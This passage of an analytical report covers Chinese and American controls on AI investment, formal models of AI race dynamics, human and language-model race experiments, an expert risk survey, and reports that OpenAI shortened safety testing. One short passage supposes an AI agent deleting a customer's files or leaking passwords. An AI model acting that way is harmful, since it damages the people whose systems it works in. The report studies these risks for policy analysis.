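China has also moved against American investment in its AI companies. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, and other regulators had told several private technology companies, including the large-model developers Moonshot and StepFun, to reject American money in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. The Decoder's *China moves to block tech firms from taking US money* and The Indian Express repeated the story, but both relied on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The commission, Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance did not immediately respond to Reuters.

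ByteDance was instead told not to allow secondary sales of its shares to American investors without clearance. In a secondary sale, an existing shareholder, such as an employee or early investor, sells shares and the company receives nothing. Blocking these sales therefore does not reduce ByteDance's budget, but it does stop Americans from increasing their stake in the company. This fits the aim Bloomberg reported, of keeping American investors from gaining stakes in technology that Beijing considers important to national security.

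Beijing has also limited Hong Kong listings by Chinese companies registered offshore. Many Chinese start-ups put their parent company somewhere such as the Cayman Islands because foreign funds can buy shares there more easily. A listing lets those funds sell their stakes. If an offshore parent cannot list, it is less attractive to foreign investors, and founders have more reason to keep the company in China.

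Chinese rules on overseas investment took effect on 1 June 2026. They let the authorities review investments and transfers abroad that might affect national security, according to The Times of India. They also cover services, such as sending technical experts overseas or training people there, so a company could need permission to move a team to Singapore even if it sent no equipment or data.

Christopher Beddor, of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, said the rules are aimed mainly at Chinese companies and investors, to stop them from taking sensitive technology beyond Beijing's oversight. James Zimmerman, chairman of the American Chamber of Commerce in China, thought it too early to say that foreign companies would change their relations with Chinese partners. The rules' effect depends largely on how often officials use their discretion. That discretion worries the US-China Economic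 and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

### The case of Manus

Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, ran into trouble with both governments. It makes an AI agent, a program that plans a task and carries out the steps with little help from the user. In the spring of 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round that valued the company at $500 million. The Treasury began to examine whether the deal complied with the outbound investment rule, which had been in force for only a few months.

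The rule's training-based thresholds did not fit Manus well because its agent ran on models that other companies had trained. Manus also moved to Singapore, after which the Treasury struggled to justify its review, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026).

Benchmark's investment initially looked like a great success. In late 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion, at least four times the valuation in Benchmark's round. The investors in that round had put in $75 million, which bought them 15 per cent of the company if the valuation included the new money. At Meta's price their stake would have been worth about $300 million, assuming Manus had issued no more shares since.

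Critics in China said the sale handed valuable technology to a rival power. Beijing opened an investigation into possible illegal foreign investment and technology exports, and by March 2026 it had reportedly barred the heads of Manus from leaving China. Beijing had blocked the acquisition by the start of July, The Times of India reported. It is unclear who now controls Manus's technology and whether its investors have kept any of the money from the sale.

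Moving to Singapore weakened the Treasury's case, but Beijing could still put pressure on Manus. Although Meta and Manus's registered company were both outside China, Manus's founders were Chinese, and an exit ban applies to a person wherever their company is registered.

The exit bans on Manus's leaders, and the official warning to MiroMind that followed, help explain why MiroMind stopped its Chinese and foreign operations from sharing code. The split may satisfy regulators, but each half now has to repeat some of the other's work. A start-up that moved to Singapore to combine Chinese engineers with American investors would face the same problem.

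Each government then moved to close the gap it had found. The Treasury's proposal would cover any company whose management a Chinese citizen can direct through shares, a contract or some other means. It would also take into account where a company mainly operates, as well as where it is formally headquartered. Rhodium thinks these changes are probably meant to prevent another case like Manus. Benchmark's investment would very likely be illegal under the new definitions, because they also treat an agent built on someone else's model as an AI system. The maximum civil penalty on a $75 million investment would be $150 million.

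According to Bloomberg, China began requiring approval for American capital because of the Manus case. Beijing investigated Manus only after an American fund had invested in the company and an American company had agreed to buy it. It can now block such an investment before it happens, at least in companies that remain under Chinese control.

### Has China replaced the American money?

Chinese AI companies did not depend mainly on American investors. Five out of six deals in CSET's count had no American investor, and those deals accounted for 63 per cent of the money. The remaining deals totalled $40.2 billion over seven years, including money from non-American investors, or about $5.7 billion a year. Alibaba and Tencent together spent more than three times that annual average on capital expenditure in a single quarter of 2026. Losing American venture capital therefore does little to limit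 the computing power that China's largest companies can buy.

Start-ups have found some replacements. Z.ai and MiniMax raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and state-backed funds invest in AI. But other private investors do not seem to have filled the gap completely. Going by CSET's figures, Chinese AI companies raised about $15.5 billion a year between 2015 and 2021, while Stanford HAI puts private investment in them at $12.4 billion in 2025. The two organisations may define an AI company differently, so the true fall could be larger or smaller. Even a flat total would contrast sharply with investment in American AI companies, which soared over the same period.

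The American rule probably explains only a small part of this weakness. It took effect in 2025, and its ban covered only the largest models and certain sensitive uses. China's economy had slowed by then, and investors had other reasons to worry about Chinese technology companies. The October proposal could do more damage, since it would cut off nearly all new private American investment in the industry. China's approval requirement could have a similar effect even if the Treasury weakens its proposal.

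Investors from other countries could replace American ones. Some American business groups support a narrow rule but fear losing their share of the Chinese market to foreign companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. The COINS Act directs the US government to encourage other countries to adopt similar controls, and Rhodium expects Washington to use trade agreements to press them to do so. Until they agree, Chinese start-ups can still look for money in Europe, the Gulf or elsewhere in Asia.

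### Did American investors bring more than money?

The US Treasury justifies the rule partly by what investors provide besides cash. Its *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* lists prestige, help with management, introductions to talent and other investors, and access to markets. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that capital can speed up the development of military technology as surely as a transfer of the technology itself.

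This argument explains the rule's exceptions, including the one for listed shares. A venture firm with a board seat may advise a company and introduce it to useful contacts, which someone who buys a few shares of Z.ai on the Hong Kong exchange does not do. CSET found that about nine in ten of the American investments were at the venture stage, when a company has few employees and an experienced investor can make the most difference. If Washington were mainly worried about the money, the exception for listed shares would be hard to defend, because a company can sell shares to the public and spend the proceeds on chips.

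There is little direct evidence of how much Chinese AI developers have gained from the help of American venture investors. The best comparison is DeepSeek, which relied on its hedge-fund parent instead. Its success shows that a Chinese developer can do without that help, but others may still benefit from it, because few start-ups have a rich parent and a founder who already knows how to run a technology business.

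Manus's price quadrupled after Benchmark invested, and an American company bought it within the year. Benchmark's name and contacts may have helped, but demand for AI agents was also growing quickly, and Benchmark presumably invested because it already expected Manus to do well. One company's success is not enough evidence to tell how much Benchmark's involvement contributed.

Ending the investments also has drawbacks for the US. American pension funds and endowments lose a share of the profits if Chinese developers succeed. American investors with seats on Chinese companies' boards learned about the companies' plans and finances, and the US will lose some of that knowledge as they sell or stop investing. Whether the security benefit outweighs these losses depends largely on how much the investors helped Chinese developers, which nobody has measured.

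Neither country's investment rules stop American customers from paying for Chinese models. The Treasury and the White House have discussed making American companies disclose on their websites when they use Chinese AI, according to a Reuters report of 18 November 2026 cited by Holland & Knight. That might embarrass some customers into switching. Customers who run open-weight models themselves pay the developer nothing, so losing them would have less effect on its income.

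## Why might a race make developers less careful?

A developer that spends another month testing a model gives its rivals a month to overtake it. If being first is valuable enough, the developer may accept a higher risk of an accident instead of waiting. In race dynamics, each competitor speeds up or takes more risk because it expects its rivals to do so. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race between the US and China would also take time and resources from safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to work together on safety.

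The argument doesn't establish how much risk a developer would take or what would make it take less. Researchers have tried to answer these questions with formal models, which show what follows from a set of assumptions. There is much less evidence about how people behave in such a race.

### A race between unequal teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. A journal published the paper in 2016, and researchers still build on its model.

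Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect this probability, because only the first AI counts.

A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

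Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities. The most capable team would like to take every precaution, but its closest rival could then overtake it by taking fewer. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can win by cutting its own safety to just below s minus the leader's lead. That is also roughly what winning is worth to the rival, since it is the chance that the rival's AI will work safely. If the rival lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − e). The rival therefore holds back as long as

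s × (1 − e) ≥ s − lead, which simplifies to s ≤ lead / e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition. That level is the leader's lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3, the leader's AI is safe only 30 per cent of the time if enmity is 1, and 60 per cent of the time if enmity is 0.5. In the second case, the rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to overtake, and letting the leader win is worth just as much to it (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 instead, the rival could win with a level just under 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it would get by letting the leader win. If enmity were 0.3 or less, the leader could take every precaution without giving the rival a reason to overtake.

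The race leaves every team worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and shows that a team's expected payoff, before anyone knows who is ahead, rises in proportion to the expected level of safety. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the winner's AI is safe a third of the time, so each team expects a payoff of one-sixth. Each would expect one-half if both could promise to take every precaution, but a team that kept this promise would lose to one that broke it.

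Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, which may not suit a race that includes both American and Chinese developers. The same reasoning works if enmities differ. Suppose an American leader has an American rival that is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.4, and a Chinese rival that is 0.4 behind with an enmity of 1. The leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.5 without tempting the American rival to overtake, but only up to 0.4 without tempting the Chinese one. The Chinese rival therefore puts more pressure on the leader, even though it is twice as far behind. If the Chinese rival's enmity were 0.5, the American rival would put more pressure on the leader. So we can't tell how much of the pressure on OpenAI comes from China just from knowing that its closest competitors are American.

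Nobody can measure these quantities for real companies. A lead of four months or 8 points on Epoch AI's index does not convert into a lead of 0.3. Safety in the model means the chance of avoiding disaster, not the number of weeks a company spends on testing, and skipping a test that would have found nothing does not lower that chance.

### More teams and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated how the risk changes with the number of teams and what the teams know. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is high, differences in capability mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. The table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when enmity is 1 and μ is 2.

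| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When capabilities are public, this is because the two best teams tend to be closer together, and a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions. On average, the gap between them is a third of the range of possible capabilities with two teams and a sixth with five.

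Extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the most risks, but they are less likely to win when they have more competitors. This effect outweighs the others if skill matters enough. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1.3 per cent with five.

The risk is lowest, or tied for lowest, when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Either of the other two cases, in which each team knows only its own capability or all capabilities are public, can be the riskier one. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if each knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if both capabilities are public. This is an exception to the claim in the paper's summary that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another.

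The situation of frontier developers is closest to the case in which capabilities are public. Outsiders compare their models within days of release, and rivals can download and study the Chinese open-weight models. The main uncertainty is about finished models that companies have not released.

In this model the smallest lead guarantees victory, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the advantage of a small lead vary. The competitors in that paper are states introducing a military technology that could cause a disaster for all of them. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a larger increase in the chance of victory.

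Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that states may compete less when they learn that they are far apart, and harder when they learn that they are close. Under the formula for the leader's safety, with an enmity of 0.5, a leader who learns that its lead is 0.4 chooses a safety level of 80 per cent, while one who learns that its lead is 0.05 chooses 10 per cent. Better intelligence about Chinese developers could therefore make American ones more careful if it reveals a wide gap, or less careful if it reveals a narrow one.

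Being behind does not always make a competitor reckless either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rival states, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology before catching up if the rivalry is only moderately hostile or the state is not very capable.

### Races with many rounds

AI companies release one model after another, earn money from each and can watch what their rivals do. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) therefore models a race with many rounds. In the model, a developer that skips precautions moves faster and avoids their cost, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings, and it may lose a round's income if others discover what it is doing. Developers gradually copy whichever behaviour earns the most.

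The result depends on how soon someone will win. Suppose the race is short enough that the final prize matters far more than the income along the way, and that careless developers work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. Two developers working at the same speed finish together and share the prize. If both are careless, they finish sooner, so each earns 1.5 times as much per round as it would if both were careful, provided it avoids a setback. Both are therefore better off being careless if the chance of a setback is below 33 per cent.

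A single developer has a stronger reason to be careless, because it can take the whole prize from a careful rival. If it is equally likely to face a careful or a careless rival, being careful is the better choice only when the chance of a setback is above 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, the developers would all be better off being careful, but competition pushes them to be careless. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and think regulating a short race would help there.

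Shortening safety tests would probably make a developer much less than 50 per cent faster. If it made the developer 10 per cent faster, the same formulas would put the dilemma zone between 9 and 70 per cent. Even a small gain in speed can therefore tempt a developer to take a large risk, because a small lead wins the whole prize.

Below the dilemma zone, the developers choose to be careless and do better as a result. But Han and colleagues count only the benefits to the developers. If an accident also harms the public, carelessness can be bad for society even when it benefits every company in the race. A 5 per cent chance of an AI disaster would fall below the dilemma zone in both examples, yet most people outside the industry would consider it far too high.

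In a long race, the income from each round matters more than a distant prize, so careful developers usually do better if careless ones are likely enough to suffer setbacks or be found out. In both short and long races, adding competitors makes the dilemma zone larger.

Han and colleagues also included developers that start out careful and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. In a short race this hardly changes the outcome, presumably because a developer that has fallen behind gains little from retaliating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can pause and start again, which gives them more scope to respond to each other.

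### Scarce resources and a shared disaster

Safety work competes with other research for staff and chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster once it is developed.

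When the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, Dziuda explained that a disaster would affect a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it might as well compete for the prize. This could help explain why some AI executives warn about the dangers of their technology while spending billions of dollars to develop it, though simpler motives could also explain that.

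Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. If there are few, each can use the extra money and chips to improve safety as well as speed, but if there are many, the extra resources increase the danger. This result does not show whether American chip controls make the race safer, because the controls restrict only one side, but it is a reason not to assume that less computing power always means more safety.

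Developers in a race can disregard the risk of a disaster that would hurt them all. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe harms every competitor equally, so the harm cancels out when each decides whether to move first. It cancels out only if a developer's own decision hardly changes the chance of catastrophe. That is a reasonable assumption for a small company far behind the leaders, but a poor one for OpenAI or Google, which could cause an accident themselves.

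In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much of a race comes from the desire to win and how much from ignoring the harm to others. In his main example, three competing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. If a common rule limited their research to the level jointly best for them, they would take 69 months. The chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent in the first case and 4.1 per cent in the second. Gan attributes about 65 per cent of this difference to the contest for the prize and the rest to each developer ignoring the danger its speed creates for the others.

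These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers would devote half their computing power to research, then worked out how strong the contest must be to make them do so, so the model is not evidence that developers are racing. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the contest's share of the difference falls to 44 per cent.

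Gan found that the race would stop if every developer published its research findings immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. By contrast, knowing only how good a rival is can make a race more dangerous. Chinese developers come closer to immediate publication than American ones, but publishing a finished model's weights is not the same as sharing each discovery as it happens. An American company can also use what Chinese developers publish while keeping its own methods secret.

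### When competition rewards safety

The gloomy conclusions of these models depend mainly on the assumptions that the winner gains much more than everyone else and that precautions slow a developer down. Both assumptions are open to question.

Several AI developers earn money at the same time, including some whose models are not the best, so the market does not look like a contest with a single prize. A lead that lasts a few months is worth much less than a permanent one, so it should justify less risk. Winning would be worth more if the first company to automate AI research could improve its models so quickly that nobody caught up.

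A developer's behaviour depends on whether its executives believe this, since they have to act before anyone knows if it is true. The same applies to governments. A model by RAND, an American think tank, is based on how countries perceive the benefits and dangers of reaching AGI first, and suggests that they will continue to have reasons to accelerate.

Some precautions don't hold a developer back, because they make an AI model more useful, for instance by helping it follow instructions more reliably or resist attempts to hijack it. Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race leaves out customers, but they are easy to add. If customers rewarded safety enough to make up for half the ground a developer loses by taking precautions, a rival would have to cut its safety by 0.6, instead of 0.3, to overcome a lead of 0.3. With an enmity of 1, the leader could double its safety level from 30 to 60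 per cent. If customers' rewards made up for all the lost ground, every team would take every precaution.

Customers are most likely to reward the kinds of safety they can see. A company that uses an AI agent to write software will soon notice if the agent deletes files or leaks passwords. The company cannot easily tell whether the developer checked that the model won't help someone make a biological weapon, and it would gain little from that check. Competition for customers may therefore make models more reliable in everyday use while doing little to prevent a rare disaster.

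Reputation works similarly to the risk of discovery in Han and colleagues' model. A careless developer whose behaviour becomes known loses that round's income because people stop using its product. That loss is a strong deterrent when a company depends on steady sales, but a weak one when a huge prize seems close. It also deters only if someone finds out, so tests by outsiders, such as AISI's, could help by making carelessness easier to see.

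Liability makes a company pay for harm to others, so it could discourage risks that customers overlook. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so if a disaster cost several times Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, most of the loss would fall on other people. Courts may also struggle to decide who is responsible when someone misuses a model, especially an open-weight model that someone else has modified.

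Customers, courts and public opinion give developers reasons to be careful, but these reasons are probably weakest for the rare disasters that most worry the people who build race models. Gan's estimates leave customers out of the developers' payoffs, so they may overstate how fast companies would race. Estimating how much difference customers would make requires evidence about real companies.

### An experiment with 338 people

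Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simplified race. They recruited participants online and paired them up, with each person playing a company developing a technology. The analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, both players chose at the same time between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, so it averaged nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and tied players shared the prize.

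At the end, only a player who had won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with how often that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

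Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment, and the data supported neither. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate task, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

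The payoffs may help explain why raising the risk made so little difference. The table shows what a player would earn on average by making the same choice in every round of a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | Safe against a Safe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
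| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

Among these simple strategies, the best choice is to do what the rival does when the maximum risk is 60 or 90 per cent, although careless players can expect to lose more at 90. At 10 per cent, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group later because their theory predicted a clearer difference there. After the first round, people in the two higher-risk groups chose Unsafe somewhat less often than those in the 10 per cent group, after adjusting for other factors, but the difference was not statistically significant.

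In an exploratory analysis carried out after their predictions had failed, Fernández Domingos and Han found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, the coefficient was 0.607, meaning the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high. For a player who had chosen Safe in the previous round and was level with the opponent, this would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 per cent.

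Fernández Domingos and Han put falling behind in their title, but their evidence that it makes players less careful is weak. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.3 times as high for each step they were behind. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis took account of each player's first choice and not significant (p = 0.113) when it didn't. But after a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, players who were further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

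Players who copy an unsafe opponent may not be acting out of fear, since the table shows that copying could simply be more profitable. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because each choice in a repeated game depends on everything both players have done before. A new experiment with these predictions registered in advance would provide stronger evidence.

In this game, a setback affected only the player who took the risk, but an accident with a powerful AI model could harm rivals and the public. People might be more careful if their choices could hurt others, or less careful if others would bear most of the harm, and the experiment cannot show which.

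The participants also had little at stake, since they could lose only their earnings from a short online game. Executives could lose a company, but they could also gain a fortune, and colleagues, directors and regulators can object to their decisions.

Finally, every participant had a rival, and no comparison group developed the same technology alone, so the experiment cannot show whether competition made people less careful. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that people already in a race become less careful in response to an opponent's carelessness.

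### The same game with language models

A month later, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play the same game and versions of it for three to five players. They found no common strategy among the models. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond very differently to an opponent's choices or to falling behind. Adding players did not consistently make the models more or less careful.

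Some models could recite the rules but had trouble keeping track of the race or calculating their expected earnings. Their choices could also change when Pham and colleagues described the same game differently. These results are a reason not to use AI models as cheap substitutes for people in such experiments, and they provide little evidence about how AI companies behave.

### What experts expect

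In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. It had three rounds between September and November 2025.

One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", defined as a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 16.6 per cent if companies and governments did nothing new to reduce the risk, and at 7 per cent if they took practical and affordable measures.

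"Catastrophic" covers a wide range of outcomes, from more than a million deaths to a financial loss of more than $100 billion. That financial threshold is slightly less than Anthropic raised in its November share sales. The estimates also overlap. If a race led a company to release a model that someone used in a devastating cyberattack, the attack could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks.

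There are reasons to treat the percentages cautiously. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. Some participants volunteered for the survey, and they may be more worried about AI risk than other experts. The definition also assumes that racing makes unsafe releases more likely, so the ratings cannot be used to test that claim.

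The survey is not fully independent of the other research either. The Anh Han, who helped write the model with many rounds, the experiment and the study of language models, is one of Saeri's many co-authors, some of whom took part in the survey as experts. With 272 participants, one person's answers would hardly change the averages, but the agreement between these studies is weaker support than if separate groups had produced them.

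The experts also seemed less worried about competition when they could choose from the whole list of risks. Each had rated the severity of risks only in areas they knew well, but when Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to name the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers.

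## Has competition shortened safety testing at American companies?

There is good evidence that safety testing got shorter at OpenAI, but it ends in April 2025 and doesn't cover other American companies. Competition probably contributed, though there is very little evidence that pressure from Chinese rivals did.

Events in late 2026 also count against the claim. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their riskiest work, and OpenAI held back a model it had planned to release.

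### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for judging whether a model could help cause severe harm and which safeguards it needs. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first major model to go through it. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. According to the copy of the article in the Sun Journal, many of these employees expected the model to pass but were dismayed that the company had treated its new policy as an afterthought.

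Members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to meet a launch date that the company's leaders had already set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. In the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*, a member of the preparedness team acknowledges that the schedule squeezed the tests and says the company was rethinking its approach.

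The single week refers only to the framework's tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports that more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. About ten weeks of that work came before the launch. The red teamers tested successive versions, so a problem absent in March could have appeared by May. Anything they found in June could only help with later updates or with features OpenAI had not yet released.

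The fixed launch date is more worrying than the short test. OpenAI was already preparing to celebrate the launch, and would have had to cancel it if GPT-4o had failed. The model passed, so nobody knows whether the company would have cancelled the launch.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they now had "just days" to evaluate a new model, compared with several months in the past (Jikguard, *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months*, 2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, but some now had less than a week (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). Some researchers also said that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for help with making biological weapons, which, if true, matters more than the shorter testing time.

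The eight accounts agree with one another and fit what happened with GPT-4o. But an outside tester sees only part of the process, and someone with five days of access cannot tell how long OpenAI's own staff spent testing earlier versions of the same model.

Five days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI published a new version of its framework, which a spokesperson pointed to when asked about the report. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it therefore built automated tests that could keep up, while experts continued to do slower, deeper studies. This is a reason why shorter testing might be good enough, but it does not contradict the testers' claim that they had less time.

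### Why days are a poor measure

Automated tests can run in parallel, so a developer can shorten testing without cutting any tests. Suppose it has 2,000 test tasks that each take a model an hour. One copy of the model would need 83 days to finish them, but 500 copies working at once would need four hours.

Other tests take time no matter how many chips a company has. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls these "deep dives". They include attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from a model, evaluations by outside organisations, and laboratory studies of whether the model helps people do biological work. Someone also has to study the results, fix any problems and test again.

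Under OpenAI's framework, every covered model goes through automated tests, each with a threshold score that suggests the model may be dangerous. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's safety leaders, receives the results. The group can conclude that a model below every threshold needs no further testing, or ask for a deep dive if it is unsure.

A few days of testing may therefore mean only that the automated results were reassuring. Relying on those results saves time, but if the automated tests are bad, a dangerous model could pass without anyone doing the slower work that would reveal the mistake. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

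More frequent testing is not always better either. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because it had found that the shorter interval led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and improving their methods. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a comprehensive assessment of a new model only if it was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. That meant either at least a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements. The policy therefore allowed a short test for a minor update.

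Knowing how long testing lasted is less useful than knowing whether testers examined the released version, whether outsiders could test it with its safeguards switched off, and whether a bad result would have delayed the launch. The newspaper reports only partly answer these questions, and the latest is from April 2025, so they don't show whether testers have had more time since.

Company policies do not show whether competition has shortened safety testing in 2026. OpenAI's framework provides for independent evaluation if the company decides a model needs deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months and aims to have outsiders review it. Since April 2026, the trust that helps oversee the company has been able to request such a review and approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers may publish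 their criticisms if they leave out confidential information. The reports are a check on the company's overall judgement, but they do not guarantee testers a minimum amount of time before each release.

### Was competition the reason?

City AM links the shorter tests at OpenAI to the company's efforts to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. The timing of GPT-4o's launch also suggests that OpenAI had competitors in mind, since it presented the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The date alone does not show that testing was rushed, but OpenAI's own staff said the company had not left enough time for it.

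Comparing GPT-4 with later models cannot show how much competition affected testing time. When OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4, it had few close rivals, few automated tests and long intervals between major models. All three conditions had changed by 2025. These changes may also have reinforced each other, because competition encourages frequent releases and automated tests make them practical.

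More frequent releases can also justify shorter tests, because each model may differ less from the one before. But if six updates in a row each seem too minor for a thorough assessment, the sixth model could be much more capable than the last one examined closely. Anthropic's six-month limit was a safeguard against this.

Companies' own policies are better evidence of how executives think about competition. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have considered what they would do if a rival took fewer precautions.

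### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's framework distinguishes two levels of danger. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes and needs safeguards during development as well.

Since April 2025, the framework has allowed OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then make the adjustment only if:

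- it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the 2025 update singled out this clause. Its conditions are stricter than the one-sentence version quoted in the news coverage, but they could still permit a large reduction in safeguards. If the rival has no safeguards, almost any that OpenAI kept would be more protective. Once a dangerous open-weight model is in circulation, OpenAI could also argue that its own model adds little to the overall risk.

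The clause covers safeguards such as refusing dangerous requests and monitoring users, but does not allow OpenAI to skip tests. OpenAI would have to announce that it was using the clause, and it has not done so in any of the statements cited here.

When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it takes into account the risk that other companies' models already create. Because this is part of the ordinary procedure, a careless release by another company could, without any public announcement, make the group more willing to approve an OpenAI model.

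OpenAI is now rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), but does not appear to have published the new version. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how the company meets legal requirements and does not replace the Preparedness Framework. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, but its Astra model seems to have reached that level before the update.

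### Anthropic's promise to pause

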